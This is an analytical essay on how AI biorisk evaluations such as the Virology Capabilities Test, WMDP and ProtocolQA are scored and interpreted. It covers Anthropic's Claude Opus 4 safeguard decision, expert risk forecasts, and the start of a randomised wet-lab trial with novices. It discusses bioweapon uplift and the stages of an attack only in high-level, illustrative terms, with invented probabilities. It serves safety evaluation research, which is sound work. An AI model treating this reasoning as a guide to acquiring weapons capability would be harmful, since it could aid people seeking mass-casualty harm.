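Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what the researcher should do next. The questions cover methods with dual-use potential and closely related methods. SecureBio left out general methods of molecular and cell biology, and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. A high score is therefore not direct evidence that a model knows the most dangerous material or can help a beginner with basic bench work.

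SecureBio's companion test, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, covers basic bench work. Reflection AI's Beam model scored 48.5% on the test's 200 questions, compared with a reference score of 33% for expert biologists. Reflection AI cautions that these scores don't establish whether a model can complete a laboratory workflow or improve a user's experiments.

For the VCT's human baseline, virologists named the methods they knew best and answered only questions about those. They averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists when SecureBio compared it with each of them on the questions that virologist had answered. This baseline favors people more than most baselines do, because virologists didn't lose marks on methods outside their specialty.

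Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, scored higher than the median virologist on the test. Nobody knew this when the model was released, because the test came out 14 months later.

### Every true statement and no false one

In the version that testers mark automatically, each question comes with a list of statements, and the candidate must pick all the true ones and none of the false ones. Suppose a question describes how a baker made a loaf that came out flat and lists five possible explanations, two of which are true. A candidate gets the mark for picking exactly those two, and nothing for picking only one of them or adding a third.

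For question *i*, let *Sᵢ* be the set of true statements and *Ŝᵢ* the set that the candidate picks. With *N* questions,

score = (number of questions on which *Ŝᵢ* = *Sᵢ*)/*N*.

A random guess on the Virology Capabilities Test is right about 3% of the time, compared with 25% on GPQA, because there are 32 ways to mark five statements as true or false. The sister test in molecular biology has four to ten statements per question, and with ten the chance falls to one in 1,024.

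The rule also stretches small differences in knowledge into large differences in score. If a virologist judges each of five statements correctly 74% of the time, and the judgements are independent, the chance of getting all five right is

0.74⁵ = 0.22.

For a model that is right 85% of the time, it is

0.85⁵ = 0.44.

These are close to the actual scores of the virologists and o3. A score twice as high can therefore reflect an 11-point difference in accuracy on single statements. The 22% score is also much better than it looks, since a virologist could earn it while judging about three in four statements correctly.

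Real judgements aren't independent, because someone who understands what went wrong in an experiment will probably get all the statements right. At the opposite extreme, a test-taker either understands a problem completely or flips a coin for every statement. The virologist's score of 22% then means understanding about 19% of the problems and getting 60% of the statements right, while the model's 44% means understanding 42% of the problems and getting 71% of the statements right. The gap per statement is still 11 points, but the model understands more than twice as many problems as the virologist. The total scores don't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

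The all-or-nothing rule makes practical sense because one bad piece of advice can ruin weeks of laboratory work. But a colleague who is right about four things out of five is still worth asking, especially if the fifth is easy to check.

Testers also have to make sure they are measuring virology and not how well a model follows the answer format. Reflection AI found that some models copied a dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, which made the marking program treat clear answers as missing. Reflection AI removed the dollar signs before marking.

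### The scores of 2026

In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The top score on the VCT's text-only questions more than quadrupled over that period, and scores have kept rising since. The right-hand column of the table converts each score into accuracy per statement, assuming that every question has five independent statements.

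| Test-taker | Score | Accuracy per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialities | 22.1% | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 82% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5, tested April 2026 | 52.0% | 88% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, tested autumn 2026 | about 61% | 91% |

SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before its release and reported that it scored higher than every virologist who had taken the test, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra about three points above GPT-6 Astra, a difference of roughly ten questions out of 322. The standard error of a 61% score on a test of that length is 2.7 points, so the difference is too small to rank the two models reliably. GPT-6.2 Astra also did worse than earlier models on two of SecureBio's other biology tests.

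Models passed human level on the VCT long ago, but the test isn't clearly saturated, because the best scores are still rising and nobody knows the highest achievable score.

An ordinary user would also not get the 61% result, because SecureBio tested a version with OpenAI's biological filters switched off and left out any questions the model refused to answer. Leaving out refusals can change a score a great deal. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions on a related SecureBio test about human pathogens. A model that refuses 35% of a test and gets 65% of the rest right scores 65% by SecureBio's method, but about 42% if refusals count as wrong. The higher score is a better measure of the model's knowledge, while the lower one is a better guide to how much of it an ordinary user could get.

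SecureBio has since revised the test to make it harder to answer through shortcuts, such as clues in the wording. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the new version too, so shortcuts explain little of its score unless the new questions are easier in some other way.

### What the answer key records

The official answer to each question is what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio therefore takes the virologists' low scores to suggest that individual experts are worse than expected at identifying their field's consensus. It thinks models do better because they have learned from papers, online forums and patents across the whole field, and so reproduce "the wisdom of the crowd".

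This seems the most plausible explanation, and it makes the result less strange but also less clear. Pooled advice is usually better than one person's, but a virologist who departs from the consensus isn't always wrong, since a method that fails in most laboratories may work in theirs. SecureBio also found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the answer key, and began to ask how to measure progress once expert knowledge "stops being a reliable yardstick".

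Donoughe takes up this problem in *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, written as he left his job as director of SecureBio's AI group. The group has found that scientists tend to overestimate how much they agree, even on topics they think are uncontroversial. One solution he proposes is to ask models to predict the results of experiments that nobody has done, and then do the experiments. The predictions can be checked against the results, so experts don't need to agree on the answer. He admits that this won't work for judging a new theory or a choice of research direction, whose value may take years to emerge.

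SecureBio notes that the VCT "does not measure hazardousness per se", because all the methods are standard ones that researchers use every day for beneficial work. The test shows that models can give specialised advice, which could serve beneficial or harmful purposes.

The Virology Capabilities Test paper offers only anecdotal evidence that models with high scores would help researchers. SecureBio asked some of the virologists whether a model that matched their own performance on such problems would make them more productive, and almost all expected large gains. But when SecureBio asked whether they used language models in their work, all said no. They were predicting the value of a tool they had not tried at work, although models already outscored most of them on the test. Biologists have since started using language models widely, but that doesn't show how much more research they do as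 a result.

### Why WMDP and ProtocolQA tell us less

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examined how eight AI companies tested their models for biological risk. Closed-ended question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three sets that companies used most were the VCT, WMDP and parts of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions from FutureHouse. Ho and Berg consider the VCT by far the most informative of the three, partly because it targets tacit knowledge and partly because it is so hard. The virologists averaged 22.1% even with internet access.

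Ho and Berg, by contrast, thought many of WMDP's questions were like items from a science quiz. Textbook facts are enough for checking unlearning, which may be why WMDP relies on them. OpenAI's o1 scored about 87% on WMDP, compared with 60% for human experts, according to AI Frontiers.

Models can also answer much of WMDP without reading the questions. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes an experiment in which three models saw only the four options for each of the 1,273 biology questions. They scored between 50% and 55%, about twice what guessing would give. All three picked the right option for 405 questions, nearly a third of the set. If their correct answers had been independent of each other, all three would have been right on only about 14% of the questions, so they were probably using the same clues. Some of those clues may be real biology, since a model that knows the subject can sometimes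 tell which of four statements is true without seeing the question. Even so, a score on these questions is weak evidence of whether a model could solve the problems they describe.

ProtocolQA, the part of LAB-Bench closest to the VCT, also deals with failed experiments. Test-takers see a published laboratory procedure with a mistake deliberately added and must identify what would fix it. Ho and Berg object that nobody knows how closely these artificial mistakes resemble the ones people make at the bench. They also point out that someone following a published procedure can look up the correct version, which makes it unclear what skill the test measures. On the multiple-choice version, o3 scored 78% and human experts 79%.

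OpenAI then made 108 of these questions harder by removing the options, so the model had to write its own answer. It gave them to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of wet-lab experience. The median scientist scored 42%, and the experts' consensus answers scored 54%. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model it compared, including o3, scored below both figures. So o3 matched the experts only when it could choose from a list. The two tests used different experts and some different questions, so comparing them doesn't cleanly measure how much the options helped. But the result is a reason for caution about the VCT, whose usual format also includes the right answers among the options.

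The same model card includes 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio, also about failed experiments. People averaged 40% on those, nearly twice the VCT baseline of 22%. "Better than expert virologists" can therefore mean scoring above 22% or above 40%, depending on which set of questions a company chose.

### The experts who saw a fivefold risk

AI Frontiers gives the most direct version of the alarming interpretation of the VCT. It argues that the world has been fairly safe from engineered epidemics until now because only a few hundred people had trained in the top virology programmes, and they did not want to cause one. Language models could give the same skills to hundreds of millions of people, some of whom might want to cause an epidemic. It concludes that publicly available models increase the risk "by orders of magnitude".

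The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried to quantify the risk by surveying 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Most of the specialists had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and wet-lab biology.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median specialist put the 2028 risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% when the institute asked the specialists to suppose that, by early 2026, an AI model had matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT.

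If those rates stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% in the first case and 14% in the second. An epidemic would still be unlikely in any single year, but an extra 1.2 percentage points of risk multiplied by 100,000 deaths is 1,200 expected deaths.

Most of the participants didn't expect a model to match the top team until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that o3 had done so by April 2025. At face value, a warning sign that specialists had said would mean five times the danger appeared at least five years earlier than most of them expected.

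The 1.5% estimate reflects more than the value of troubleshooting advice. Someone told that AI will match the best virologists years earlier than expected will also expect models to be better at everything else by 2028. Several of the institute's other hypothetical AI advances raised the estimate by a similar amount.

A later survey fits less well. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 experienced forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to estimate the risk for the same year, 2028, after o3 had already met the condition. If meeting the condition meant a risk of 1.5%, their estimates should have been near that, but the median was 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% after the participants learned that AI had helped novices in a wet-lab trial less than most of them had predicted.

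The later figure suggests that a warning sign can look more decisive while it is still hypothetical. It doesn't prove the earlier figure wrong, because the two surveys asked different people and estimates of such small risks vary widely. In the second survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%.

The first survey's fivefold increase is also well short of "orders of magnitude". AI Frontiers gets its larger figure by counting everyone who can use a chatbot as having a virologist's skills. This is the strongest form of the bottleneck premise, and the specialists evidently didn't accept all of it.

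They also thought that safeguards would greatly reduce the risk from the same capability. Their median estimate was 1.25% in another scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to produce live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass their safeguards and the law required companies that make DNA to screen their customers and orders.

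### What a beginner could do with the answers

In a VCT question, a virologist has already noticed that something is wrong, decided which details matter and photographed the right thing, which greatly helps whoever answers it. A beginner might do none of this. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Cai (2025), who works on these tests at SecureBio, calls the VCT "pretty limited" because it measures only a single exchange. In a real conversation, a model could help a beginner by asking for missing details, but the beginner could also misread the reply or leave out something important each time. A single-exchange test can't show which effect is larger.

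SecureBio accepts that asking such detailed questions takes some expertise. It replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can take a beginner to the point where they get stuck, and that the VCT covers the problems virologists think people are most likely to fail on without experienced guidance. This is a good argument for using the VCT instead of WMDP, but it assumes that beginners get stuck on the same problems as virologists. Someone who has never kept cells alive may fail much earlier, on something no virologist would think to write a question about.

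The deeper disagreement is about tacit knowledge. Some of it is knowledge that experts have never written down, and a model's VCT score is real evidence that it has picked up a good deal of this. The rest is physical skill, such as a steady hand, which no written question can test. Sceptics think physical skill is a major obstacle for an amateur. Ho and Berg suspect that the sceptics overstate this obstacle somewhat, since virologists discussing these risks don't seem to rank it far above others. Donoughe goes further, suggesting that tacit knowledge matters less than many people think, because in his group's experience scientists overestimate how hard it is to put their knowledge into words.

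The VCT gives good reason to abandon the view that AI could never learn what virologists pass on in conversation, but much less reason to abandon doubts based on manual skill or equipment. Virologists point out that the relevant laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire secretly, although Ho and Berg add that many people already have access to one.

AI Frontiers also points out that some companies set the threshold for a dangerous model so high that a real virologist, who has the skills to do serious harm, would fall below it. This criticism is fair wherever a company treats scoring below experts as proof of safety. But a virologist who scores 22% also has years of practice and usually a laboratory, while a chatbot user with a model that scores 61% may have neither. A model that matches a virologist's score is therefore not necessarily as dangerous as the virologist, so that score can't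 simply serve as the threshold for models.

The VCT was useful for ruling out danger while models did badly on it. Ho and Berg regard a low score on such tests as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but they consider a high score highly ambiguous. The leading models now all score high, so the test no longer provides that reassurance, and nothing equally clear has replaced it. For this reason, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, even though they found no strong evidence that models could enable an amateur to make a weapon.

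SecureBio reports in *2025 in Review* that all the leading AI companies have cited its tests in their safety documents, but says that how the scores translate into real-world risk "remains an open question". Ho and Berg think that answering that question will probably take trials in which people do physical laboratory work. They expect those trials to have flaws too, because supplying the laboratory removes an obstacle that an attacker would face, and a trial that lasts a few weeks gives participants less time and less reason to persist than a determined attacker would have.

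## The Claude Opus 4 decision: from question scores to a judgement about weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had put on any earlier model. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo reported that the company's chief scientist thought the newest AI models might be able to help would-be terrorists make biological weapons. Anthropic formally found only that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could give such help. It had not established that the model could do so.

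Opus 4 had beaten the virologists' average on the Virology Capabilities Test. But Anthropic's system card, the document it published about the model's testing, suggests that this score mattered much less in the decision to apply safeguards than a trial with people and the opinions of experts.

### Safeguards for a model that might be dangerous

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds and lists the protections a model needs once it reaches one. The threshold in this case covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company must also apply the stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), when it has not yet determined that a model is "sufficiently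 far below" the threshold.

Anthropic had also partly made the decision in advance. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after its previous release, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined whether they were necessary. It wanted to practice using them before they were needed, and it reserved the right to remove them if further study showed that the model did not require them.

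The main new safeguard was a set of separate language models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of help with biological weapons. Anthropic aimed it at long projects in which someone uses the model repeatedly, because the experts it consulted thought most of the danger lay there. It did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up. A question set tests one answer at a time, so it doesn't measure the kind of help that worried Anthropic most.

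### Two question sets among seven tests

Seven of the tests in the system card concerned the ASL-3 threshold. Only two of them, the Virology Capabilities Test and four parts of LAB-Bench, were clearly question sets with an answer key. (Ho and Berg's figure of 40% covers all ten of Anthropic's biology tests, and also counts tests that a computer grades automatically.)

The table gives results for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which share a system card. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under its older, weaker protections.

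| Test | Anthropic's bar | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
| LAB-Bench, four parts | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Close on three |
| 33 open questions about weapons, marked by experts | Better than experts on 27 | 17 | 17 |
| Long virology task 1 | Under 50% rules out, over 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Under 50% rules out, over 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
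| Planning trial with people | Uplift of 2.8 or less acceptable, 5 or more a significant added risk | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Conversations with biodefence experts | No fixed bar | Substantially more risk at some stages | Some improvement, too little to increase harm |

The missing seventh test was a design task with several conditions. Every model met some of the conditions and none met all of them.

Both models beat the experts on the virology exam, so their scores on it can't explain why Anthropic treated them differently. Sonnet 3.7 had also beaten the experts, and Anthropic had cleared it too. The two models differed in the planning trial, in the long virology tasks and in the assessments of experts who tried to get harmful help from them. Some of Anthropic's outside testers reported that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

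By contrast, Opus 4 outperformed the experts on 17 of the 33 open-ended questions about weapons, one fewer than two older Claude models had. Anthropic gave this result little weight because the scores depended heavily on who graded the answers.

Anthropic did not apply its numerical cutoffs mechanically. Opus 4's 83% on the first virology task was above the cutoff for ruling the danger in, yet the company did not conclude that the model was dangerous. Sonnet 4's scores on both tasks fell in the middle zone, which called for further evaluation, and Anthropic judged the model to be below the threshold.

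A good reason to discount those virology scores is that they credit a model with the best of five attempts. Anthropic raises the same objection to a creative biology test, where Opus 4 averaged 0.45 per attempt but scored 0.81 when only the best of 30 attempts counted. It preferred the average because an attacker couldn't tell which answers were right. Presumably, neither could a novice with five answers to a virology task. Ho and Berg note that one could call the company's decision process "rather opaque", and the table supports that description.

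### A planning trial just under its limit

The planning trial came closest to measuring uplift. Groups of eight to ten hired participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet group averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic measures uplift as the ratio of the averages, which was 2.53 for Opus 4.

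That is below 2.8, the limit Anthropic had set for acceptable risk. The company decided that it was too close to the limit to rule the danger out, and a rough calculation supports it. Anthropic gives the two averages as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13%. Suppose that 13 points is the standard deviation among nine people in each group. Each average then has a standard error of 13/√9, or about 4.3 points, and the relative standard error of the ratio is

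√((4.3/25)² + (4.3/63)²) = 0.19.

The 95% range for the uplift is therefore about 1.8 to 3.6, and the limit is well inside it. If the 13 points are a standard error, the range is wider. Most of the uncertainty comes from the internet group. If that group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, and the Opus 4 group had produced the same plans, the uplift would have been 2.86, which is over the limit.

The upper bar, a fivefold uplift, may have been impossible to reach. Ho and Berg point out that five times the internet group's 25% is 125%. If the rubric stops at 100%, even a group that wrote perfect plans would have shown only a fourfold uplift. In that case the trial could have ruled the danger out but could not have confirmed it, whatever the Opus 4 group scored.

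A ratio of marks is also different from a ratio of risks. Every participant, including those with Opus 4, made at least one critical error, and a plan with a critical error fails however many marks the rest of it earns. But Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that participants with Claude 4 models made substantially fewer such errors, and a plan with only one critical error may need only one correction to work. Anthropic calls written trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real attempts, which also depend on practical skill, materials and persistence. It says it used a similar limit anyway, to be cautious.

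Despite its faults, the trial required participants to work out what to ask and which replies to believe, which a question set does not. It also found a larger effect than earlier trials had. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed a RAND trial with 45 participants and an OpenAI trial with 100. Neither found that a language model gave a statistically significant advantage over the internet. Models improved a great deal between those trials and 2025, so the results don't conflict.

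Few developers ran such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies in July 2025 and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic.

### Why a low score settles more than a high one

Anthropic divides its safety tests into those that can rule a danger out and those that can rule it in. Most are the first kind. Anthropic says that ruling a danger in is harder and usually requires a trial with people.

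An invented example shows why one exam can be good at ruling out and bad at ruling in. A developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model could give dangerous help. Of all models that could, 98% would pass a certain exam, because the help requires the knowledge that the exam tests. Half of the harmless models would pass as well, because knowledge alone isn't enough to make a model dangerous. If the new model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to

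(0.02 × 0.2)/(0.02 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.01, or 1%.

If it passes, the chance rises only to

(0.98 × 0.2)/(0.98 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.33, or 33%.

A fail nearly settles the matter, while a pass leaves the model more likely harmless than dangerous.

The conclusion of this example depends mostly on the 98% figure, which a developer has to support with evidence. LAB-Bench shows how easily the true figure could be lower. Anthropic's threshold was human-level performance on all four parts, and Opus 4 fell short because it was much worse than people at reading scientific figures. But a user can often describe a figure in words, so a model that reads figures badly might still give dangerous help. Anthropic also ran these questions without search or biology software, although an attacker could use both. A low score under those conditions is weaker reassurance than the example suggests.

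### When every model passes

Suppose models improve until 97% of the harmless ones pass the exam too. The result then barely changes the developer's estimate that a model is dangerous. The estimate stays at 20% after a pass and falls only to 14% after a fail, because dangerous models fail almost as often as harmless ones.

This had already happened to the Virology Capabilities Test at Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic called the test saturated because even Sonnet 3.7 beat the human baseline. Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was 43.8% and the questions can't be so faulty that half are unanswerable. They are right that the test wasn't saturated, and it kept distinguishing between models for another year and a half. But it could help rule out danger only while models scored below the threshold, and by then the leading ones no longer did.

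Anthropic could have raised the threshold, but nobody knows what score indicates that a model can give dangerous help. The experts' average was at least a natural choice. A developer that raised the threshold to 60% after its model scored 45% would have trouble justifying that figure.

The alternative is to use harder tests, on which a low score can still give reassurance. Anthropic used several for its next threshold, ASL-4, which concerns helping state weapons programmes with moderate resources. On four of six computational biology tasks, Opus 4 scored clearly below the level at which Anthropic would start to worry, and an outside expert found it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7.

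Even so, some of the harder tests were already losing their usefulness. Models got very high scores on some of the computing tasks by finding the answers in the scientific literature, although Anthropic had wanted them to work the answers out. The creative biology questions had no human baseline yet. SecureBio, which wrote them, expected experts to score about 10%, and Sonnet 3.7 had already scored 41%.

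### What eight developers disclosed

In their June 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg compared Anthropic with seven other developers. They found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for biological risk. Meta reported testing Llama 4 but gave almost no details. OpenAI described four tests for its o3 and o4-mini models. Google DeepMind described five for Gemini 2.5 Pro, four of them closed-ended.

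Anthropic had published the most and was the only company to state a risk threshold for individual tests. Its decision attracts so much criticism partly because outsiders can check its arithmetic. They can't do that when a company publishes only "we tested for this and found no problem".

Unlike most private tests, question sets let outsiders read sample questions, see what a score means and compare models from different companies. For example, nobody outside Anthropic could tell how o4-mini would have done in the company's planning trial, although the model was broadly as capable as Opus 4. Ho and Berg accept that some details are too dangerous to publish, but publishing the highest possible mark on a rubric would pose little danger. They also point out that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, and they would trust outside testers more.

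Ho and Berg found no strong evidence of either danger or safety in these tests, so they agreed with Anthropic about the safeguards.

### From an answer to an attack

Even a good answer from a model provides only information. To carry out an attack, someone would also need hands-on skill, materials and suitable equipment, and would have to test whether the work had succeeded, while avoiding notice throughout. Peppin and colleagues describe access to information as typically an early stage in this chain, and they recommend that researchers study the whole chain instead of only the biological information models can provide.

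A simple calculation shows what difference the rest of the chain makes. Suppose a project has four stages, the first of which is getting the knowledge right, and that the chances of success are 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. (These numbers are invented and don't describe any real project.) If the stages are independent, the chance of getting through all four is

0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.003, or 0.3%.

If the group had a perfect source of knowledge, the first chance would become 1 and the total would rise to 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1%. That is 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times the original total, and better knowledge alone cannot raise it further.

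The cap depends only on how hard the first stage was without AI. If the chance of passing that stage had been 0.01, the total would have risen from 0.01% to 1%, a hundredfold increase. Someone who expects AI to raise the risk by orders of magnitude must believe either that almost nobody could get the knowledge before, or that AI also helps at later stages. The fivefold rise in the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey would require a starting chance of 0.2 or less if only knowledge changed.

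A small cap doesn't make the risk negligible. If a hundred groups tried, each with a 0.3% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 26%. If each had a 1% chance, it would be 63%.

### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Real stages aren't independent, and the errors this causes run in both directions.

A model that can answer questions can usually also help with organising, buying and troubleshooting. If it raises the chance of success at each of the four stages by half, the overall chance becomes 0.45 × 0.15 × 0.3 × 0.75, or about 1.5%. That is five times the original figure and higher than the figure for perfect knowledge, although no single stage has become easy.

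Success at different stages also tends to go together, because a well-organised group is likely to be good at several of them. If the second and third stages were independent, with chances of 0.1 and 0.2, the chance of clearing both would be 2%. But if every group that clears the second stage is also skilled enough to clear the third, that chance is 10%, and the original total was already 1.5%.

The opposite error arises when AI brings in less capable people. Groups that could master the knowledge unaided were probably also better than average at lab work. Suppose the other 70%, who get through the first stage only with a model's help, have half the usual chance at each later stage. Their chance of finishing is an eighth of 1%, so the overall total rises from 0.3% to just 0.39%, an increase of 1.3 times instead of 3.3.

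Groups can also try again. A stage with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Retrying only helps if the group can tell that it failed, has materials left and hasn't attracted attention, and repeated attempts make attracting attention more likely. A model that is good at troubleshooting would be most useful when a group is retrying, which is the best reason to take the virology exam seriously.

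Anthropic does a more elaborate version of this calculation, estimating how often someone would complete the whole process with and without the model. But it admits it is not sure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world.

### The argument over tacit knowledge

Much of the disagreement about the later stages is over whether tacit knowledge is a serious barrier. The best-known case that it is comes from two scholars of past weapons programmes, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley in *Barriers to Bioweapons* and Kathleen Vogel in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* They argue that analysts pay too much attention to materials and written instructions. Programmes with plenty of both still failed or fell far short of their aims, because the know-how belonged to experienced teams and was hard to pass on. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that secrecy and poor management made things worse by keeping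 specialists apart.

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND, an American research institute, disagree in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). They argue that safety assessments overstate the barrier, because people without formal training have carried out complicated technical tasks, and because much of what laboratory workers know can be put into words, which a language model can then supply.

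Each side relies on a selection of cases. The failed programmes had several problems at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure was due to missing know-how, and none of them had an assistant that could answer questions at any hour. The amateurs' successes show that the barrier can be overcome, but not how often, because people who give up seldom leave a record.

Anthropic has a little experimental evidence from a 2024 pilot in which eight people followed basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference. But both groups did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a bottleneck than many people think.

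The hint is weak. The pilot had only eight participants, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Everyone did well, which left little room for a model to improve the results. The procedures were also fairly basic, whereas the historians' argument is about difficult work by whole teams. A much larger randomised trial has since given novices harder laboratory tasks.

The virology exam is relevant to only part of this dispute. A high score is evidence that a model can supply unwritten advice, but not that it can supply manual skill, and the historical cases don't show clearly which of the two was missing.

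### How companies use question sets in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The new version puts less emphasis on determining whether a model has crossed individual thresholds and more on assessing overall risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 still includes the virology exam as one of three automated tests for the lower of two thresholds. That threshold covers help with known weapons and is close to the one in the Opus 4 decision. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model has crossed it, so it treats Mythos 5.1 as if it had and applies the matching protections. It also says it may spend less time on the question when the protections are already in place. An even higher exam score would therefore not change Anthropic's decision,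 and only a surprisingly low one could.

The higher threshold concerns new weapons. A model crosses it if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could not, based mainly on experts' assessments. Biologists who worked with the model on dangerous scenarios gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4, the rating for saving an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third chemist gave it 0.

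In a harmless exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, which suggests that the model made up for much of the expertise the microbiologists lacked. But the specialists caught technical problems that the model had not flagged.

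A question set would mostly miss the weaknesses Anthropic lists. Mythos 5.1 had few new ideas, began with over-optimistic plans and gave some figures that turned out to be guesses. It corrected itself readily when someone challenged it, but a user has to know enough to do so. Exam scores don't reflect this need for expertise, because the answers are checked against a key.

In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 was below the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

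OpenAI also distinguishes a "High" level of danger, which concerns help to people with modest training and resources, from a "Critical" level, which concerns help to experts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the company rates both GPT-6.2 models High for biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for the two levels.

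OpenAI's documents still include question sets. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life sciences research, includes an open-ended version of ProtocolQA and a virology troubleshooting test, along with newer tasks such as predicting how a protein will function.

OpenAI has also begun to try something close to Donoughe's proposal for moving beyond expert consensus. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test called Bio-Probe, for which seven academics supplied 21 experimental results they had not yet made public. The model reads about each experiment and estimates the probability that the result will support a given hypothesis. The answers can't have been in the training data. But the test is very small, and OpenAI calls it exploratory. If each result counts as one yes-or-no prediction, random guessing would get at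 least two-thirds right about one time in ten.

In 2025, Google DeepMind relied on question sets more than the other two companies did. By the argument above, those tests would have been useful only while its models scored badly on them.

Replacing exams with expert opinion has a drawback. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers agree with Anthropic's conclusion but object that it relies too much on the subjective ratings of a few people, possibly fewer than ten. They want more experts, independent checks and new automated tests. They also suspect that one of the existing automated tests understated the model's ability, because they estimate that its human competitors had two to ten times its resources.

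Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is below the higher threshold, but wants to know what numbers would have put it above. In the latest exercise, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days without the model to reproduce the plans they made with it in 16 hours. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. No plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic's old cutoff on the virology exam was probably set at the wrong score, but anyone could tell when a model had passed it.

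## The wet-lab trial: novices with AI models at the bench

Grading a written plan doesn't show whether its author could carry it out. In the summer of 2025, a research non-profit called Active Site put 153 beginners in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave half of them AI models, and counted how many got their experiments to work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind. It is also the most direct test so far of whether models that score well on biology questions help people in the laboratory, because the team chose the models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, ProtocolQA and a set of questions about joining DNA.

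### A stocked laboratory and no instructions

Most participants (81%) were undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects, about a third from other sciences and engineering, and the rest from the humanities and elsewhere. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the group with models and 76 to the group without.

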